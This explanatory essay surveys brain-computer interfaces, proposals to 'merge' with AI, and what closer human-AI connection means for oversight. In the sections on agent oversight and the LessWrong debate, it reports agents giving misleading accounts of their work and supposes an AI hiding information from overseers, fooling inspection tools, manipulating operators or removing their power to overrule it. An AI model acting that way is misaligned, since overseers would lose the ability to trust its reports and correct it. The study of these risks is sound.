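# Shared interfaces between human operators and AI systems: perceiving what the machine perceives, and what that does to oversight

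## What can be shared between a person and a machine, and what oversight requires

A shared interface is a channel that carries information, control or both between a human operator and an AI system while the system is working. A screen and keyboard are one example. Researchers have also built closer channels, such as steering wheels that push against a driver's hands, robots that respond to an observer's brain signals, and implants that pass signals into the brain. Some engineers and founders propose that people should stay in charge of AI by joining themselves to it through these closer channels, often because they think speech and typing are too slow to keep up with a machine. No existing interface carries an AI system's experience to a person, if it has any.

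The operator is the person who directs or supervises an AI system or robot while it works. Oversight is a person's ability to notice that the system is going wrong, judge the problem correctly, and change or stop what the system does in time. Whether a closer connection between operator and system improves oversight depends on what they share through it and on what the operator can then do.

### Four things an interface can share

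A machine can share its inputs, such as what its sensors pick up, by sending them to the person supervising it. A delivery robot, for example, can send its camera picture to an operator at a desk a few streets away. The inputs of an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using other software) are mostly text: the user's request, the files it has opened, and the results its tools return. Engineers call this material the agent's context.

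The machine's internal state is what it has computed from its inputs: where the robot places the kerb, how probable it rates a collision, which route it has selected, or the numerical activity inside a neural network. Giving an operator the same inputs does not reveal this state. An operator may look at the same picture the robot is processing, see a child in it, and not know that the robot has classified the child as a post.

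The machine can also detect the operator's reactions, even when the operator doesn't intend to send anything. A camera can follow the operator's eyes, a watch can record the pulse, and electrodes can pick up the brain's response to a surprise. The machine can then slow down or ask for confirmation.

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same task at the same time, and each contributes part of the command. For example, if the operator nudges the joystick left and the robot's software adds a correction to the right, the wheels follow the sum. An AI copilot shares control in this way by guessing what the user intends and adding its own commands to the user's.

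Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, treats two-way exchange as what separates AI from older machines. The system monitors the user's physiological, cognitive and emotional state, while the user follows the system's state through several senses. Xu adds that humans should keep the authority to decide, and grants that the metaphor of human-AI teamwork may lead designers towards systems that people cannot control. That worry seems right as far as it goes, since even extensive two-way exchange does not settle who makes the final decision.

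### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity for a computer, sends signals into the brain, or both. According to *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 8663:2025 defines a BCI as a direct communication link between the central nervous system and external hardware and software. The link is direct because, unlike a mouse or a microphone, it doesn't require the user to move or speak.

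A read interface takes information out of the brain. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the process into five stages in *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*. Sensors record brain activity, and software filters out noise, such as the electrical traces of muscle movement. An algorithm then extracts the informative features, and a model trained on earlier recordings matches them to a command. Finally, a device carries out the command while the user watches the result and adjusts. Casey Harrell, who has the degenerative disease ALS and cannot reliably move his mouth or hands, uses a system of this kind almost every day. Nick and Harrell explain in *Living life through a brain-computer interface* that when Harrell tries to speak, four arrays of electrodes record the resulting activity in his motor cortex, and a computer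 turns it into words. The device decodes an attempted action, and Chen and colleagues warn against calling such systems mind-reading.

A write interface puts information into the brain, usually by stimulating nerve cells electrically. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* counts both stimulation and the control of external devices as normal outputs of a BCI. Most of the work is medical. Bloomberg's *Why Brain Implants Are More Than a Sci-Fi Fantasy* (2026) lists paralysis, blindness and hearing loss among the targets. Sensing a machine's state without using eyes, ears or skin would require a write interface. The US Government Accountability Office's *On the Horizon* (2026) still treats implants that augment healthy people as a future prospect, with risks to privacy and security.

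A passive BCI is a read interface that picks up reactions the person does not deliberately produce. *Consent in flux* contrasts it with active BCIs, which require a mental task such as imagining a movement, and with reactive ones, which rely on the user's attention to an outside stimulus. *BrainForm* (2025) gives emotion and error detection as examples of what a passive BCI can infer. The error-related potential, the brain's response to seeing or making a mistake, appears within about half a second, well before most people could say what was wrong. It is not yet a judgment, and the person has had no chance to reconsider it.

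Implanted BCIs have electrodes on or in the cortex. They record a cleaner signal because the electrodes are close to the nerve cells. But Chen and colleagues note that surgery risks infection and bleeding, and that the body's reaction to the electrodes degrades the contact over time.

Non-invasive BCIs work from outside the skull, most often by electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG is fairly cheap and follows changes in time closely, but it locates activity poorly, and muscle movements and nearby equipment contaminate the signal. BCIs in general also have low information rates and need frequent recalibration. Chen and colleagues estimate that 15 to 30% of users never gain reliable control, even after long training.

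### Translated signals and shared experience

When an operator sees red on a thermal camera's screen, they learn that something is warm. The camera has measured infrared radiation and stored it as numbers, and its designer could have chosen to represent them with green or a rising tone instead. The red is a translated signal, which is a machine state converted into something a human can perceive. Shared experience in the strict sense would be a single conscious state that two subjects both have. The operator and the camera could share a sensation of red in this sense only if the camera had sensations, and whether any experience can belong to two subjects is a further philosophical question.

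Even an implant that turned a camera's readings directly into pulses in the visual cortex would deliver a translated signal, because somebody would have to decide which reading produces which pulse. Such decisions matter for oversight. If a display shows everything above a certain temperature in the same red, the operator cannot distinguish a hot engine from a burning one, or tell from the display that anything is missing.

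### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk and to know what would avert it), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control and good intentions depend mostly on sleep, staffing and incentives, and an interface can affect them only a little. It is more useful to judge an interface against five needs: causal power, two separate parts of epistemic access, time, and independence. Sterz and colleagues discuss the last two among the circumstances that help or hinder oversight.

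An overseer needs relevant information, meaning facts that bear on whether this system is going wrong now. The overseer also needs to understand that information, since ten thousand lines of log may convey nothing. There has to be enough time to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. The overseer also needs authority to act, which means both a working way to change or stop the system and permission to use it. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not function. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an illusion of control, in which the person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so.

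Among the requirements of oversight, a closer connection most plainly threatens independence. Overseers are independent when their judgment neither comes from the system they are judging nor is shaped by it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a computer's high estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending. The estimate acts as an anchor, making the judge more likely to rate the risk as high and more alert to facts that agree with it. One remedy is to withhold the machine's output until the person has reached a view.

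A related failure is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to act on wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. The effort finding matters here because interface designers control how much effort a correction takes.

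*Article 14*, the human-oversight rule of the EU's AI Act, requires that high-risk systems come with suitable interface tools, and that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, though this is a weaker requirement than independence from the machine. The article does not specify how much time they should have.

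### Where people now fail to oversee AI agents

AI agents make all five needs harder to meet. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an overseer would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the data it passes to them, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other agents, all produced faster than anyone can review them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action an agent takes during a long task. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is, supported by monitoring, batch review and other AI systems.

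*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that even expert users of coding agents rarely follow them in real time. It draws on interviews with 17 developers, most of whom used agents daily. Most never chose to look at an agent's written reasoning. This was partly justified, because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly, and what an agent said it was doing could differ from what it did. They found it harder to review the finished code than code they had written themselves. Their authority over the agents was also partial. One developer found that an agent that had gone astray did not recover when given the right information, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. The interviews date from the summer of 2025, so the details may have changed with newer agents, and 12 of the 17 developers worked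 at one company.

Asking people to approve actions one at a time does not fix this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent, which normally asked permission before it ran a command. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for that checker, and testers have less to lose than people working on their own files, so the human refusal rate may be higher in real work. These caveats less easily explain the decline within a session, which fits what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Anthropic says people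 approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that people exercise judgment when asked about something that merits a decision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports a similar pattern from an earlier Anthropic study, in which experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often but also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. However, users who interrupt only when something looks unusual will miss problems that look normal.

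*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch defects in an AI agent's code that automatic checks miss. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such silent defects. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Tasks in which they caught the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8 for the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not prove that slower checking would have caught more. Still, participants could work on a task until they were satisfied, and when they missed a defect they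 had stopped too early. A visible failure made them more careful only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task whose checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between, though that last figure rests on six people.

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded heart rate, breathing and eye movements, hoping these would show when someone had stopped paying real attention. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones, and eye movements gave no reliable marker. A better sign was how much of the time the person's hands were still, as would be expected of someone reading. The study did not use EEG, but its results count against simply assuming that a machine could tell from a person's body whether they are overseeing it well.

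Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who hand their work to agents lose, over time, the skill they would need to check it, a process they call "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper, and its evidence on the use of AI agents in particular comes partly from users' own reports. They also see a threat to the overseer's independence, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did, and an agent's explanation can anchor the person who reads it. In their view, a human in the loop is a real safeguard only if that human can "independently see into the loop".

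More information alone would not have prevented most of these failures. Anthropic's testers could see the dangerous command, and the programmers could see the code. A channel that shows the machine's internal state, or lets the operator feel it, might make a problem easier to understand or quicker to notice. But it also gives the operator one more thing to attend to, and it comes from the system the operator is supposed to judge. Each interface should therefore be assessed by which of the five needs it helps meet and which it makes harder to meet.

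## The proposal to merge with AI in order to stay in control

The boldest claim for a closer connection is that people can stay in charge of very capable AI only by joining themselves to it, which supporters call a merge. The best-known supporters founded or work for companies that build AI or brain interfaces, and have argued for a merge in interviews, essays and blog posts, with little technical detail. Although they use the same terms, they disagree about why a merge would help and which way the information would flow.

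### The proposal in its advocates' words

Elon Musk gave the most influential version of this proposal in 2017, when he explained to the blogger Tim Urban why he had started Neuralink, a brain implant company, in an interview for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Musk expected AI to far surpass human intelligence, and his warnings had not persuaded anyone to stop building it. He worried about how slowly people can tell a computer anything, especially when typing with two thumbs on a phone. He argued that if people are "too slow to talk to", the AI will carry on without them, and that the more separate it is from them, the more likely it is to turn on them.

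Musk said that with a fast enough brain interface, the AI "wouldn't be 'other'". He compared it to a third layer of the brain. The cortex does most of a person's reasoning, and the limbic system, a set of older structures, is involved in emotions and drives. People experience both as themselves, and Musk thought a closely connected AI could come to feel like part of the self in the same way. He also hoped that billions of people with such extensions would decide about the future together and that no single person or company would monopolise AI.

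Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk, gave a different reason in the same year. In *The Merge*, he argues that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". He hardly mentions bandwidth, the rate at which a channel carries information. He also thinks the merge has already begun. His evidence is that phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and no one person understands the algorithms behind them. These are all examples of machines steering people, and Altman does not explain why a closer connection would let people steer the machines instead.

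On 15 January 2026 OpenAI announced an investment in Merge Labs, a research company developing BCIs. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of $252 million for the whole funding round. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives more modest reasons than Altman's essay does, and doesn't mention keeping AI under control. It says that computers become more useful whenever people gain a more direct way to express what they want, and that BCIs would let anyone interact with AI naturally and at much higher bandwidth. AI would help by working out the user's intent from limited and noisy signals.

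Naomi Bashkansky resigned from OpenAI in July 2026 to join Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain activity into text without surgery. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), she describes the future she expects in three scenes, which she calls optimistic but highly plausible. In 2027, she wears a headband while reviewing the work of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Every ten seconds, software turns her vague reactions into written requests and sends them automatically. By 2030, AI companies train their models to take in her encoded brain activity directly, and Conduit has started work on write interfaces, which send information into the brain. She writes that controlling an agent without sensing it is like being able to move your arms after losing all feeling in them: "I want to *feel* what my Codex feels." By 2035, the AI is like a sixth sense and another limb,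 and she borrows Musk's phrase to say that it is no longer "other".

Unless Codex has experiences of its own, Bashkansky would feel a translated signal in 2035. The order of her forecasts matters more for oversight, because for years the new information would flow from the person to the machine. That would make the machine easier to direct, but checking it requires information to flow the other way, and in the 2027 scene she still checks her agent's graphs by looking at them on a screen.

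### The argument in premises

None of these texts contains the whole argument. In its strongest form it might run as follows:

1. People will build AI systems that think and act much faster than people do and outperform them at most intellectual work.
2. If such a system remains separate from people, they will not be able to oversee it from outside for long, and its goals may conflict with theirs.
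3. The main obstacle to a person working as one with such a system is the slow channel between them, because people think much faster than they can speak or type.
4. A BCI can speed up this channel by orders of magnitude.
5. Once the channel is fast enough, the AI becomes part of the person, and the person's goals direct what it does.
6. Enough people can have such interfaces before separate AI systems escape control.
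7. Therefore people who want to stay in control should develop these interfaces as quickly as possible.

Oversight failures among today's users of coding agents lend some support to the second premise. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly argues that society will struggle to keep its "collective grasp on the world" without an accelerated fusion of man and machine. Several critics of the merge also accept that people may lose control of separate AI systems. They disagree with its advocates about the remaining premises, of which the fifth is the hardest to defend. Two people can communicate very well and still want different things, so the speed of a channel doesn't determine whose goals prevail.

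### Whether the channel is the bottleneck

The claim that people think much faster than they can communicate is open to measurement. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected estimates of how much information people handle per second in tasks from typing to memory contests. They measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. For each task they ask how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, and they ignore differences that don't affect the result, such as how hard a typist strikes a key. An expert types 120 words a minute, or two words a second:

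2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

A character of English carries only about one bit of information because the surrounding text makes it predictable. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

People who only have to look and remember do little better, which suggests that slow fingers are not the reason for such a low figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or roughly 2^65, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. In a recent record the competitor did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits a second. The senses are much faster. A single cone, one of the eye's colour receptors, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million cones in one eye have a combined capacity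 of about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister put the ratio between what the senses gather and what behaviour uses at about 100 million to one, and they consider it unexplained.

Other estimates give different numbers but still leave a large gap. Zheng and Meister's table also includes 39 bits a second for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading English. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimates only 13 for conversational English, because it accounts for how well a listener can predict the next word from context. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure of 10 contested and cites an older table that gives vision 10 million bits a second and conscious processing at most about 40, a ratio of 250,000 to one. Even the article that made Musk's case includes a graph that puts thinking at 30 bits a second. An interface that transmitted thoughts at that rate would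 be three times as fast as an expert typist, a real gain but far short of an improvement by orders of magnitude.

Current implants are slower than a healthy person's voice. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* lists speech implants that reached 62 and 78 words a minute, or about 5 and 6.5 bits a second, assuming five characters a word and one bit a character. It compares them with 36 words a minute for typing on a smartphone and 160 for conversation. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, a man with ALS used such an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, averaging 56 words a minute. In formal tests it decoded more than 99% of his words correctly. This greatly benefits someone who has lost clear speech to illness, but a person who can talk would communicate at about a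 third of their usual speed.

Suppose an AI agent produces 100,000 words in an hour, counting its reasoning, its code and the results its tools return. Real agents vary widely. By the same conversion, 100,000 words come to 500,000 bits. The table shows how long one person overseeing the agent would need to take it all in at these rates.

| Way of taking it in | Bits per second | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
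| Reading, on Zheng and Meister's figures | 28 to 45 | 3 to 5 hours |
| At the speed of thought in the Wait But Why graph | 30 | 4.6 hours |
| Listening to speech at 160 words a minute | 13 | 10.4 hours |
| At Zheng and Meister's typical rate for human tasks | 10 | 14 hours |
| Through an imagined write interface as fast as the home speech implant | 4.7 | 30 hours |
| Through one eye's cones at full capacity, with no need to understand anything | 1.6 billion | 0.0003 seconds |

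Researchers obtained these rates by different methods, so the times could easily be off by a factor of two or three. A screen can already show text faster than anyone can read it, so a better channel into the brain would not reduce the hours of work. In the hour the agent takes to write 100,000 words, an operator could take in about 7,200 of them at 10 bits a second, or about a third of them at the fastest reading rate in the table.

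A summary would help far more than a faster channel. If the agent condensed an hour of its work into 2,000 words, the operator could read them in about five minutes. But the agent would then be choosing what the operator saw, so the operator's oversight would no longer be independent of the agent.

Urban put to Musk the objection that thinking is the bottleneck, since a computer would still think much faster than a person with a perfect interface. Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve everything, but said that raising it by orders of magnitude would improve matters and was "directionally correct". His answer defends faster interfaces as one useful step, but gives up the claim that they would be enough for a person to keep pace.

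A second answer is that researchers have measured only what people do with ordinary bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, grants that plans or meanings could flow faster inside the brain, and leaves the question of how much faster to experiments. Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, expresses a related reservation in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), calling the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but suggesting that unconscious processes such as walking might run much faster. Jiang still doubts that human communication would grow in step with the hardware. The number of electrodes determines how much neural activity a device can record, but software can decode only part of that activity, and the person has chosen to express only part of what is decoded. Jiang expects real gains at first, because an interface can bypass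 damaged nerves and reduce errors, then diminishing returns as the limit becomes how fast people can form and confirm their intentions.

The most detailed reply comes from the implant company Paradromics, which has an obvious interest in the matter. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, written for the company, Angle accepts that people make decisions slowly but argues that a BCI needs a high data rate anyway. He argues that an electrode array has to record a lot of activity to find a simple intention, just as a speed camera has to photograph a number plate in fine detail to capture a few characters. He adds that people value more than the outcome of a task. In his imaginary fairground game, a player throws a basketball into one hoop when a picture shows a cat and into the other when it shows a dog. Each decision carries one bit, but nobody would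 enjoy the game if a machine announced "cat" and threw the ball for them.

Angle is right about patients who want to see or move again, but that isn't a reason to expect better oversight. His remarks on the senses come closer to giving a reason. He writes that having so much data available lets people quickly extract what they need. An operator who can see the whole scene decides which few bits matter, whereas one who hears only the machine's description depends on what the machine selects. A rich channel could therefore protect the operator's independence even if the operator thought no faster. But the eyes already provide such a channel, so an advocate of implants would have to identify something an operator needs to perceive that a good display cannot show.

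### What the forums made of it

Much of the debate about BCIs and AI safety has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum focused largely on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* reviews the arguments and uses Robert Long's division of the uses of BCIs into enhancement, merge and alignment aid. Enhancement makes people more capable, for example by giving them a larger working memory. A merge joins a person and an AI into some kind of combined system. An alignment aid uses recordings of brain activity to teach an AI what people value. An alignment aid can work with a read interface alone, while a merge of the kind Musk describes also needs a write interface. Success in decoding speech is weak evidence that a merge is near, because decoding only requires reading from the brain.

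The argument on niplav's list most relevant to oversight is that a person connected to an AI might follow its thinking in real time and catch it doing something undesirable, such as hiding information in its output. This would first require turning the AI's internal state into something a person can understand, and researchers who could do that could also show the result on a screen.

This is close to niplav's main objection, that merging is "just faster interaction". Someone at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, inspect its neural network and analyse its behaviour, so a BCI speeds up these methods without adding a new one. If the interface makes a supervisor twice as effective and the AI then becomes twice as fast, the advantage is lost. In the example above, doubling the operator's intake from 10 to 20 bits a second would cut 14 hours to 7, but an agent that wrote twice as much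 would bring it back to 14. BCIs would also speed up the researchers who are making AI more capable.

niplav's review raises two further objections, both about manipulation. Write access to the brain would give a hostile AI a direct way to influence its operator. Even without write access, an AI that understood both human psychology and the tools used to inspect the AI might alter its own network so that those tools gave misleading results. After weighing the arguments, niplav thought BCI research was about one and a half times as valuable for alignment as before, but still preferred work on understanding neural networks.

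A fixed gain in speed can be decisive when there is little time to act. If an operator is supervising a vehicle, half a second may prevent a collision, no matter how much more text the AI can write in that time. Half a second helps very little with an agent that works for hours and hides its mistakes in ordinary-looking code. Tom Burns's *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety* takes up the more practical, time-critical use, examining whether BCIs could support real-time human oversight and faster intervention within five years, and whether this would be technically and economically feasible. The project is meant to produce a research roadmap, not a working interface. But its goal, unlike that of the merge, is specific enough for an experiment to show whether a given device helps.

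### What it would mean to merge

niplav could find no public explanation of what merging with an AI would consist of, or how it would make the AI safe, and considered this worrying given that Musk had founded a company on the idea. The review tries out several meanings. The person might rate possible outcomes, and the AI would then pursue the ones they preferred. Or the person might do the long-term planning and leave the short-term steps to the AI, in which case the human part would hold the whole system back and rivals without one could overtake it. The person might also have the power to overrule the AI's decisions. But an AI that is pursuing some other goal would have a reason to remove that power, so the arrangement is safe only if the AI already accepts correction.

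Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, objects that Altman uses "merge" to mean anything from friendship with a chatbot to uploading human minds to computers. Torres asks who would own those computers and who would be let in, and expects the very rich to keep everyone else out. The article is harsh about their motives, and uploading is much more extreme than wearing a headband. But the question of access also applies to Musk's version, in which billions of people must have these extensions for power to be widely shared.

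Altman's essay offers a partial reply by describing the merge as a gradual process that can take many forms. Such a process can be real before anyone has defined it. But if close friendship with a chatbot already counts as a merge, then a merge can happen without giving anyone more control over AI.

Musk offers a clearer test, which is whether the AI feels like part of you. According to Urban, if it did, you would say "I got it" when the AI solved a problem, and a disagreement with it would feel like a debate inside your own head. The better the merge did on this test, the less independent an overseer's judgment would be. A judge who sees a computer's risk estimate knows where it came from and can set it aside, but someone who experienced the AI's suggestions as their own ideas could not.

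His comparison with the brain has a similar weakness. It places the AI above the cortex as the cortex is above the limbic system, so the reasoning person takes the place of the drives. *We have to Upgrade*, a forum post that supports augmenting people, accepts this role and suggests that humans might become something like the amygdala of a new and larger brain (the amygdala is a small structure involved in fear and other emotions). People would supply the motives and the AI would do most of the thinking. That could be a good outcome if the AI reliably served those motives, but ensuring that it does is the alignment problem the merge was supposed to solve. niplav also argues that the brain's layers are a poor model for a system that is more intelligent than the person and has different goals.

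Bashkansky comes closest to answering the complaint about vagueness, because she describes what the user wears, what the device sends and what the agent does in response. Her 2027 scene also shows a problem of authority. While making coffee, she briefly thinks about a lunch meeting, and her agent decides, without being asked, to update a graph she might want there. Jiang argues that a decoded brain state becomes a person's expression only when they select, recognise and authorise it, since a brain may prepare a word or an action that the person then rejects. Automatic sending removes that step. This does little damage when the agent only updates a graph, but it would be alarming if the agent had access to a bank account.

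Bashkansky also says that decoding need not be perfect. She compares brain data to a rough satellite position that becomes useful when combined with a map. In this case, the map is a language model that has the context. The poorer the signal, the more of the message comes from the model's guess about what the user meant. One AI is then partly writing the instructions that another AI carries out, and the user may find them plausible without having thought them.

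### Whether the interfaces will come in time

Musk told Urban in 2017 that people without disabilities would be able to use brain interfaces in about 8 to 10 years, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked for patients. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* said flatly that this was not going to happen. Musk's forecast pointed to 2025 to 2027, and in 2026 the US Government Accountability Office still described implants that augment healthy people as a future prospect. Musk considered the timing crucial because he did not want digital superintelligence to get too far ahead of a merged interface.

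*We have to Upgrade*, which dates from 2023 at the latest, comes to a bleaker conclusion from a similar starting point. It estimated that people were about 15 years from being able to upgrade their minds and about 6 years from losing control of AI, with wide margins of error on both. One commenter thought 15 years was far too optimistic, because researchers don't know how to raise ordinary human intelligence significantly, and even if a method worked in chimpanzees today, adapting and testing it for humans could take 15 years by itself. Another commenter argued that enhanced people would keep up with advanced AI for a few weeks or months at most, because AI research would keep improving the machines while human brains stayed much the same.

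*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a two-hour workshop where sixteen researchers and specialists examined the timing problem. They sorted their ideas into six groups: extracting human knowledge from brain data, enhancing people, studying how people form values, combining human and AI thinking ("cyborgism"), emulating whole brains on computers, and using brain signals as rewards for AI. They then ranked the groups by feasibility, development time and likely benefit to alignment. The approaches they thought would help most were also the least feasible and the slowest. Cyborgism, the closest of the six to a merge, did worse still, because they judged it slow and difficult but didn't expect an especially large benefit. These are quick judgments by a small group about only six categories, so they show what some specialists believed in 2023 and are not a forecast.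 But the group's explanation for the slow pace is sound. Brain hardware develops more slowly than software, and devices that enter the body also need long safety testing.

Advocates have suggested several ways to narrow the gap. Some commenters expect profitable medical and consumer products to pay for faster progress, and *We have to Upgrade* expresses hope that AI itself will speed up the science. Conduit avoids surgery, which should make it easier to recruit volunteers and collect data. Bashkansky reports that its models' predictions improve linearly with the logarithm of the hours of recording, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the data by the same factor. If one step takes the company from 1,000 hours to 10,000, the next equal step takes it to 100,000.

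The remaining suggestion is to slow AI down. Workshop participants listed this as an option but thought financial and personal incentives would make it hard to achieve. One commenter, who had left a neuroscience doctorate after concluding that AI would arrive before useful brain enhancement, wanted to delay AI by about 20 years and thought this would be easier than speeding up the neuroscience. Bashkansky likewise writes that how superhuman AI becomes by 2035 depends on what society decides. But a society that could hold AI back for 20 years would already have, through laws and agreements, much of the control that Musk wanted to secure by merging. The merge would then be something to work on during the delay. Even on Bashkansky's optimistic schedule, work on the part an overseer most needs, the channel from the machine into the person, begins only around 2030.

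## Sending information into the brain

A merge between humans and AI would depend on interfaces that send information into the brain, and simple versions of these already exist. Engineers can make a blind person see a spot of light, or make a paralysed person feel pressure on a finger that nothing has touched. The person then has to learn what these sensations mean.

### How stimulation produces a sensation

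Nerve cells signal with electrical pulses, so a current from outside can set them off. In intracortical microstimulation, fine electrodes in the cortex deliver pulses measured in millionths of an ampere. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces*, give the classic rule for how far the effect reaches:

I = k × r²

The current I needed to activate cells at a distance r from the electrode is I = kr², where k is a constant, so reaching twice as far takes four times the current. Under this rule, the activated cells would fill a sphere around the electrode, but later imaging showed them sparsely scattered, because the current also excites long nerve fibres that pass near the electrode.

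Transcranial magnetic stimulation needs no surgery. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which passes through the skull and induces a current in the tissue beneath. Light can drive nerve cells directly only after researchers give the cells a gene for a light-sensitive protein, a method called optogenetics. Some retinal implants instead use light to carry a picture to a chip, which stimulates the cells electrically.

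Focused ultrasound sends sound waves through the skull so that they converge on one spot and change how the cells there fire. Volunteers have reported seeing flashes when researchers aimed it at the visual cortex, but its effects on experience are less dependable than its effects on brain activity. In *Transcranial focused ultrasound stimulation of cortical and thalamic somatosensory areas in human* (2023), stimulating the brain's touch circuits for one hand produced an EEG response in every volunteer, though only some felt anything. In *Unilateral online ultrasound stimulation of early visual cortex suppresses responses* (2026), ultrasound instead weakened the brain's response to things people were looking at.

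What a person perceives depends mainly on which part of the brain is stimulated. *Linking Electrical Stimulation of Human Primary Visual Cortex* (Winawer and Parvizi, 2016) describes patients who had electrodes in the first visual area of the cortex. Stimulation there made them see phosphenes, flashes or spots of light without a source. Each phosphene appeared at the point in the visual field that the stimulated patch normally responds to, and it grew as the charge increased. Stimulating the touch area produces tingling, numbness or pressure in the matching part of the body.

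These areas are laid out like maps, so an engineer can choose where a sensation appears by choosing where to stimulate. Nobody has found a comparable map for thoughts such as "the agent has deleted the wrong file". Such a thought probably depends on coordinated activity across many regions, whereas an electrode activates whichever cells and fibres lie near it. Stimulating areas that respond to whole objects can produce richer experiences, such as the faces one patient reported seeing, but these are still visual experiences and don't convey facts.

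The meaning therefore has to be learned. Hu and colleagues describe owl monkeys that learned to tell four stimulation patterns apart and used them to find food behind one of two doors. Rats learned to treat stimulation of their touch cortex as an infrared sense, with pulses that became more frequent as the infrared signal grew stronger, and could still distinguish it from a touch on the whiskers. Learning also depended on where the stimulation was applied. A monkey stimulated in the posterior parietal cortex, which combines information from several senses, never learned to use the signal, possibly because it produced no distinct sensation. All these animals had long training on narrow tasks with rewards. *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology* reports that people with retinal implants also built up a personal "lexicon of flashes" with the help of memory, touch and hearing. An operator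 with a write interface would likewise have to learn a code, and would receive a translated signal.

### BrainNet

*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) connected people in groups of three so that two could advise the third without speaking, writing or moving. Fifteen healthy adults in five groups played a simplified Tetris in which the only decision was whether to turn a falling block upside down to fill a gap in the bottom line. The two senders could see the gap, but the receiver, who made the decision, could see only the block. All three sat in separate rooms.

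To answer, a sender attended to one of two lights, which flashed 17 times a second for "rotate" and 15 times a second for "do not rotate". The visual cortex responds at the frequency of the light a person attends to, so software could identify the answer by comparing the strength of the two frequencies in ten seconds of EEG. A magnetic coil over the receiver's visual cortex then delivered one pulse for each sender. For each receiver, the researchers had already found an intensity that produced a phosphene, a perceived flash of light, ten times out of ten and a weaker one that never did. A phosphene meant "rotate" and no phosphene meant "do not rotate". The receiver then decided, also by attending to a light, and the block fell halfway. The senders could see the result and advise once more, so the receiver had a chance to correct a mistake.

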